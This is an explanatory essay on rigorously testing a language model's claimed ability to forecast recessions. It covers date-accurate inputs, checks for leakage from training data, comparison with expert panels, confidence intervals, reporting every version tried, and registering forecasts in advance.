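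Small choices of this kind can greatly change a result. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study of how widely social media posts spread. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten re-posts was right almost 100% of the time, because few posts get that many. On the same data, a model that predicted the number of re-posts explained only about 35% of the variation.

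They propose registering a plan in two stages. Before any modelling, researchers write down the outcome, the test data, the scores, any thresholds and the rival methods. Once the model is final, but before the test, they record its settings, any changes to the plan, and whether they have already seen the test data, which is always the case for US recessions. Registration therefore stops the company from changing the rule after the published run, but not from testing several versions privately and registering the best one. Having an outside tester choose the rule makes that harder.

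### Step 2: Rebuild the inputs by date

The company used today's statistics and a search engine with a date filter. The tester replaces the statistics with the figures available at each date, and the search engine with complete runs of newspapers and official reports up to that date. In the company's test for May 2000, one search result was a history of the internet boom that its publisher had updated after the crash. Without that page, the model's probability of a recession falls from 38% to 19%. The 2001 recession drops out, leaving five.

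Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, want researchers to log the prompts, documents and decision times so that an auditor can check each forecast. They reviewed 164 conference papers on language models in finance and found that only 26.8% acknowledged leakage. They consider the objection that the expense of archived data puts small research groups at a disadvantage, and answer that researchers without the data should make a narrower claim. That seems right, and it applies even more to a company that can afford the data.

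### Step 3: State the model and its release date

A backtest should name the exact model version, because a developer may sell several versions under one name. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) has 14 items, including the exact version, the date of access, the full prompts, the settings and the number of runs. A panel of 80 experts, including economists, voted on the items. An item on the risk that the model had seen the test material in training did not get the required two-thirds majority and is only optional, so a company could complete all 14 items without mentioning leakage.

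Economists have more specific guidance in *Large Language Models* (2024) by Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan. For forecasting, their main requirement is "no training leakage", meaning that overlap between the training data and the test sample must not affect the measured accuracy. The bias depends on this ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{text was in the training data} \mid \text{researcher chose it})}{P(\text{text was in the training data})} - 1$$

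If the texts a researcher picks are likelier than others to have been in the training data, and the model does better on such texts, the test overstates its accuracy. Ludwig and colleagues describe several ways to avoid this:

- Use a model with published, fixed weights and test it only on documents that appeared after the weights did.
- Use confidential documents that could never have entered the training data.
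- Draw a random sample from a known collection, so that the choice is unrelated to what the developer trained on.

Random sampling doesn't fix a test on past recessions, because it supports conclusions only about the collection sampled. If the model has memorised most of the past, a random sample of past dates will accurately measure how well it does on the past, including what it gets right from memory.

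Testing every case has a similar limit. Ludwig and colleagues point out that a researcher who uses the complete population can only describe that population. All eight recessions since 1968 are a complete population, so the company may report that the model's answers matched seven of them, but it can't infer from this how the model will do on the ninth.

Suppose the company released its model in March 2026. The model would still have five hits, but all eight recessions came before the release, so it may have learned about every one of them. The company would also have to show that it had not changed the model while keeping the same name. Ludwig and colleagues advise against closed models for this reason, and cite evidence that the same prompts to GPT-4o gave different results from month to month with no announced update. Paleka and colleagues are less worried, since most developers give each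 version its own name and don't change its weights. A tester can reduce the risk of a change during the test by running all the forecasts within a few days.

### Step 4: Test for leakage

Ludwig and colleagues tested GPT-4o for memorised text by giving it the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills introduced in the US Congress and asking it to write the rest. It reproduced 344 exactly. When they told it to ignore everything after the date of the bill, it still reproduced 330. With financial headlines from 2019, exact matches rose from 60 to 73 when the instruction was added.

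GPT-4o also correctly predicted whether a bill would pass the House 91.2% of the time, and the Senate 92.5%. But only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate, so always predicting failure would have been right 92.6% and 94.0% of the time. The exact completions are much better evidence of leakage than the accuracy.

For the company's five remaining hits, the tester runs three checks:

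1. Read the explanations. In February 2019 the model names a disease outbreak as the main threat to growth, which hardly any economist did at the time. The tester sets the 2020 recession aside.
2. Change the date. The tester gives the model the same figures labelled as 2030, without the documents, which would give the period away. For November 1972 the probability falls from 46% to 19%, and for February 2007 from 52% to 17%. The tester sets both recessions aside.
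3. Scramble the figures. Kong and colleagues recommend nonsense inputs as a control. With figures in random order, the model still gives a 49% chance of recession in February 2007, so it is probably reacting to the date.

Two hits remain, for the recessions that began in December 1969 and January 1980. The number of real hits could be as high as five, because the other three warnings may still have contained some skill. It could also be zero, because a pass does not guarantee that nothing leaked, as Eliseev and Seleznev say of their own tests.

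### Step 5: Ask the experts' question on the same date

The SPF panel forecasts the chance that output will fall, not the chance of a recession. For each survey deadline, the tester therefore gives the model only the figures the panel had and asks for the chance of a fall in output four quarters ahead.

Next, the tester sets the warning threshold so that the panel also gives 54 false alarms. At that threshold the panel catches three of the eight recessions, about what chance would produce, since a forecaster who warns at random a third of the time catches 2.7 on average. The yield-curve equation, with the same number of false alarms, catches five.

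If only the two hits that passed the checks are real, the model did worse than the panel. If all five are real, it beat the panel by two recessions and tied with a one-input equation. Either way, the results don't support the company's claim that its model foresaw what experts missed.

### Step 6: Report scores with intervals

The table shows the uncertainty around each count. The last column gives the chance that a forecaster who warned at random on a third of all dates would catch at least as many.

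| Stage of the test | Hits, of 8 | 95% interval for the true hit rate | Chance of doing as well by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's claim | 7 | 47% to 100% | 0.3% |
| Written rule | 6 | 35% to 97% | 2% |
| Inputs rebuilt | 5 | 24% to 91% | 9% |
| Leakage checks | 2 | 3% to 65% | 80% |

Seven hits would have been hard to explain by luck, even with so many false alarms. The leakage checks matter most here, because a low p-value is evidence against luck but can't show whether the model had memorized the outcomes from its training data.

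The model's probabilities may also be no better than the panel's. On the panel's question, the model has a Brier score of 0.119, slightly better than the panel's 0.126, but its lead ranges from −0.015 to 0.028 when the tester resamples whole years.

A real study ended in much the same way. In *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model that reads market notices improves forecasts of sudden price jumps in Australia. They froze their plan and ran the final test once, on data from after the model's release. The test had 30,720 forecasts at each horizon but only five spikes, on three days. For forecasts a day ahead, the language model's features improved the Brier score by 0.37%, with an interval from −9.74% to 1.39%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the test neither established nor excluded an effect.

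They are also open about the weaknesses of their plan, and disclose far more than most company announcements do. They stored the plan on their own computer, so no outsider can confirm its date, and they amended it 44 times, often after seeing development results. They added the day-ahead question only after a promising early result.

### Step 7: Report every version tried

According to its records, the company tried 40 combinations of model and prompt and announced the best. The typical combination caught three recessions under the company's own loose rule. If all 40 had no skill, were independent and warned on a third of dates, the chance that at least one would catch seven or more recessions is about 10%. The chance is about 55% for six or more and 97% for five or more.

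In *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning*, Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz (2018) describe an absurd trading strategy that earned nearly 6% a year from 1963 to 2015 and gained almost 50% during the financial crisis. It bought shares whose ticker symbol had S as its third letter and bet against those with U there. They found it by searching thousands of letter combinations. The strategy did even better after 1988 than before, so checking it on the later half of the data would not have exposed it as a fluke.

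Prompts and models can matter as much as letters. When Ludwig and colleagues used language models to label texts and then estimated economic relationships from the labels, a different model or prompt could change the sign of the estimate. The form for the *GUIDE-LLM* reporting checklist has a place for prompt changes, including whether researchers made them in response to interim results, but it only encourages authors to name the other models they tested. Naming them should be compulsory for a backtest.

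After all seven steps, the company could fairly say that its model gave warnings before some past recessions and on a third of quiet dates, and that the test showed no reliable advantage over professional forecasters.

### Which claims each kind of evidence supports

Kong and colleagues accept a backtest that fails any of their requirements only as a stress test or a proof of concept. That rule is sensible for someone about to invest money, but it is too strict for crisis prediction, because different kinds of evidence fail in different ways and still support some narrower claims.

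| Evidence | What the company may claim | What it supports about crises |
|---|---|---|
| Past test with an instruction to ignore later events | The system runs and gives plausible answers | Nothing about foresight |
| Past test that passed leakage checks | Named checks found no leakage | A reason to start a live test, and weak evidence of skill, especially for famous crises |
| Dated model | A model of this size forecast this well without later knowledge | Real skill if it beats the experts, but for the US at most three recessions are available (2001, 2007–09 and 2020) |
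| Test on events after release | This version forecast this well over this period | So far, mostly its false alarms in the US, and a few crises elsewhere |
| Live record | Forecasts published in advance did this well | The strongest evidence, once there are enough crises |

Sarkar and Vafa recommend using models with known training cutoffs to remedy leakage. The ChronoGPT series has yearly cutoffs going back to 1999, early enough to test it on the last three US recessions, but its models are so small that we would learn little about the commercial system if they failed.

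A test on events after a model's release is weaker than a live record, because the tester knows the outcomes while choosing the questions and documents that reveal those outcomes can leak into the test. Neither problem can arise in a live record if the forecaster publishes every forecast.

### What can be tested sooner

A live test of US recession forecasts would take longer than anyone's career, so testers need events that happen more often. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2009), Didier Sornette's group at ETH Zurich forecast the ends of smaller bubbles within about six months, because great crashes come once or twice a decade at most.

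For economic crises, the equivalents are single quarters of falling output, 30% falls in bank shares, and currency crises. These tests assume that skill at predicting small downturns carries over to large ones, which nobody has shown. They can still expose a bad system quickly. If a model can't predict which countries' output will fall next quarter, we have little reason to trust its forecast of a banking crisis two years away.

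Using many countries helps even more. The United States would take about 260 years to have the 36 independent recessions needed to tell a 40% hit rate from a 20% one. The 63 countries that An and colleagues studied together have about five recessions in an ordinary year, so seven years would be enough if those recessions were independent. With a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same year, it would take about ten. The IMF's April and October forecasts would provide the expert benchmark.

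Testers should also ask for probabilities at several horizons, from the current quarter to four quarters ahead. They can score the nearest forecasts within months. Comparing horizons also helps show whether a model in a past backtest was remembering outcomes, because forecasting skill should decline at longer horizons, as the SPF panel's does, while accuracy from memory may not. If a model's skill barely falls between the current quarter and three quarters ahead, it most likely remembers the outcomes.

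### Registering forecasts now

A developer can start a live record today without publishing forecasts that could move the market. Sornette and colleagues kept each forecast in a private file and published only its digital fingerprint, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. They posted the fingerprints on a public server that recorded the date, and they promised to reveal every forecast, right or wrong.

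In May 2010 the researchers opened their first four forecasts. Brazil's share index and the gold price had changed direction within the forecast windows. A European bond index had turned just before the forecast, and cotton was still rising. The third round, in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010), covered 27 bubbles.

Their scheme proves when they made a forecast, but they did not specify what would count as a success, and they acknowledged that a precise definition would have been better. A crisis forecaster should register the scoring rule along with the forecasts: the list of countries, the definition of a crisis, the horizon, the expert benchmark and the date of the final score.

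Paleka and colleagues suggest that final claims about AI forecasters should ideally rest on whether the systems can make a profit in live prediction markets, with results broken down by topic and forecast horizon. This test would give a system no credit for copying the market price. But few crises have a market, so a backtest will usually have to compare the system with recorded expert forecasts.

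Models also change faster than crises occur, and the company will probably have replaced a model before its forecast for the following year can be scored. The company should keep running the old model on the same questions as the new one, which a developer with fixed weights can do at little expense. Otherwise each new model starts with no record, and the company will be tempted to substitute another backtest.
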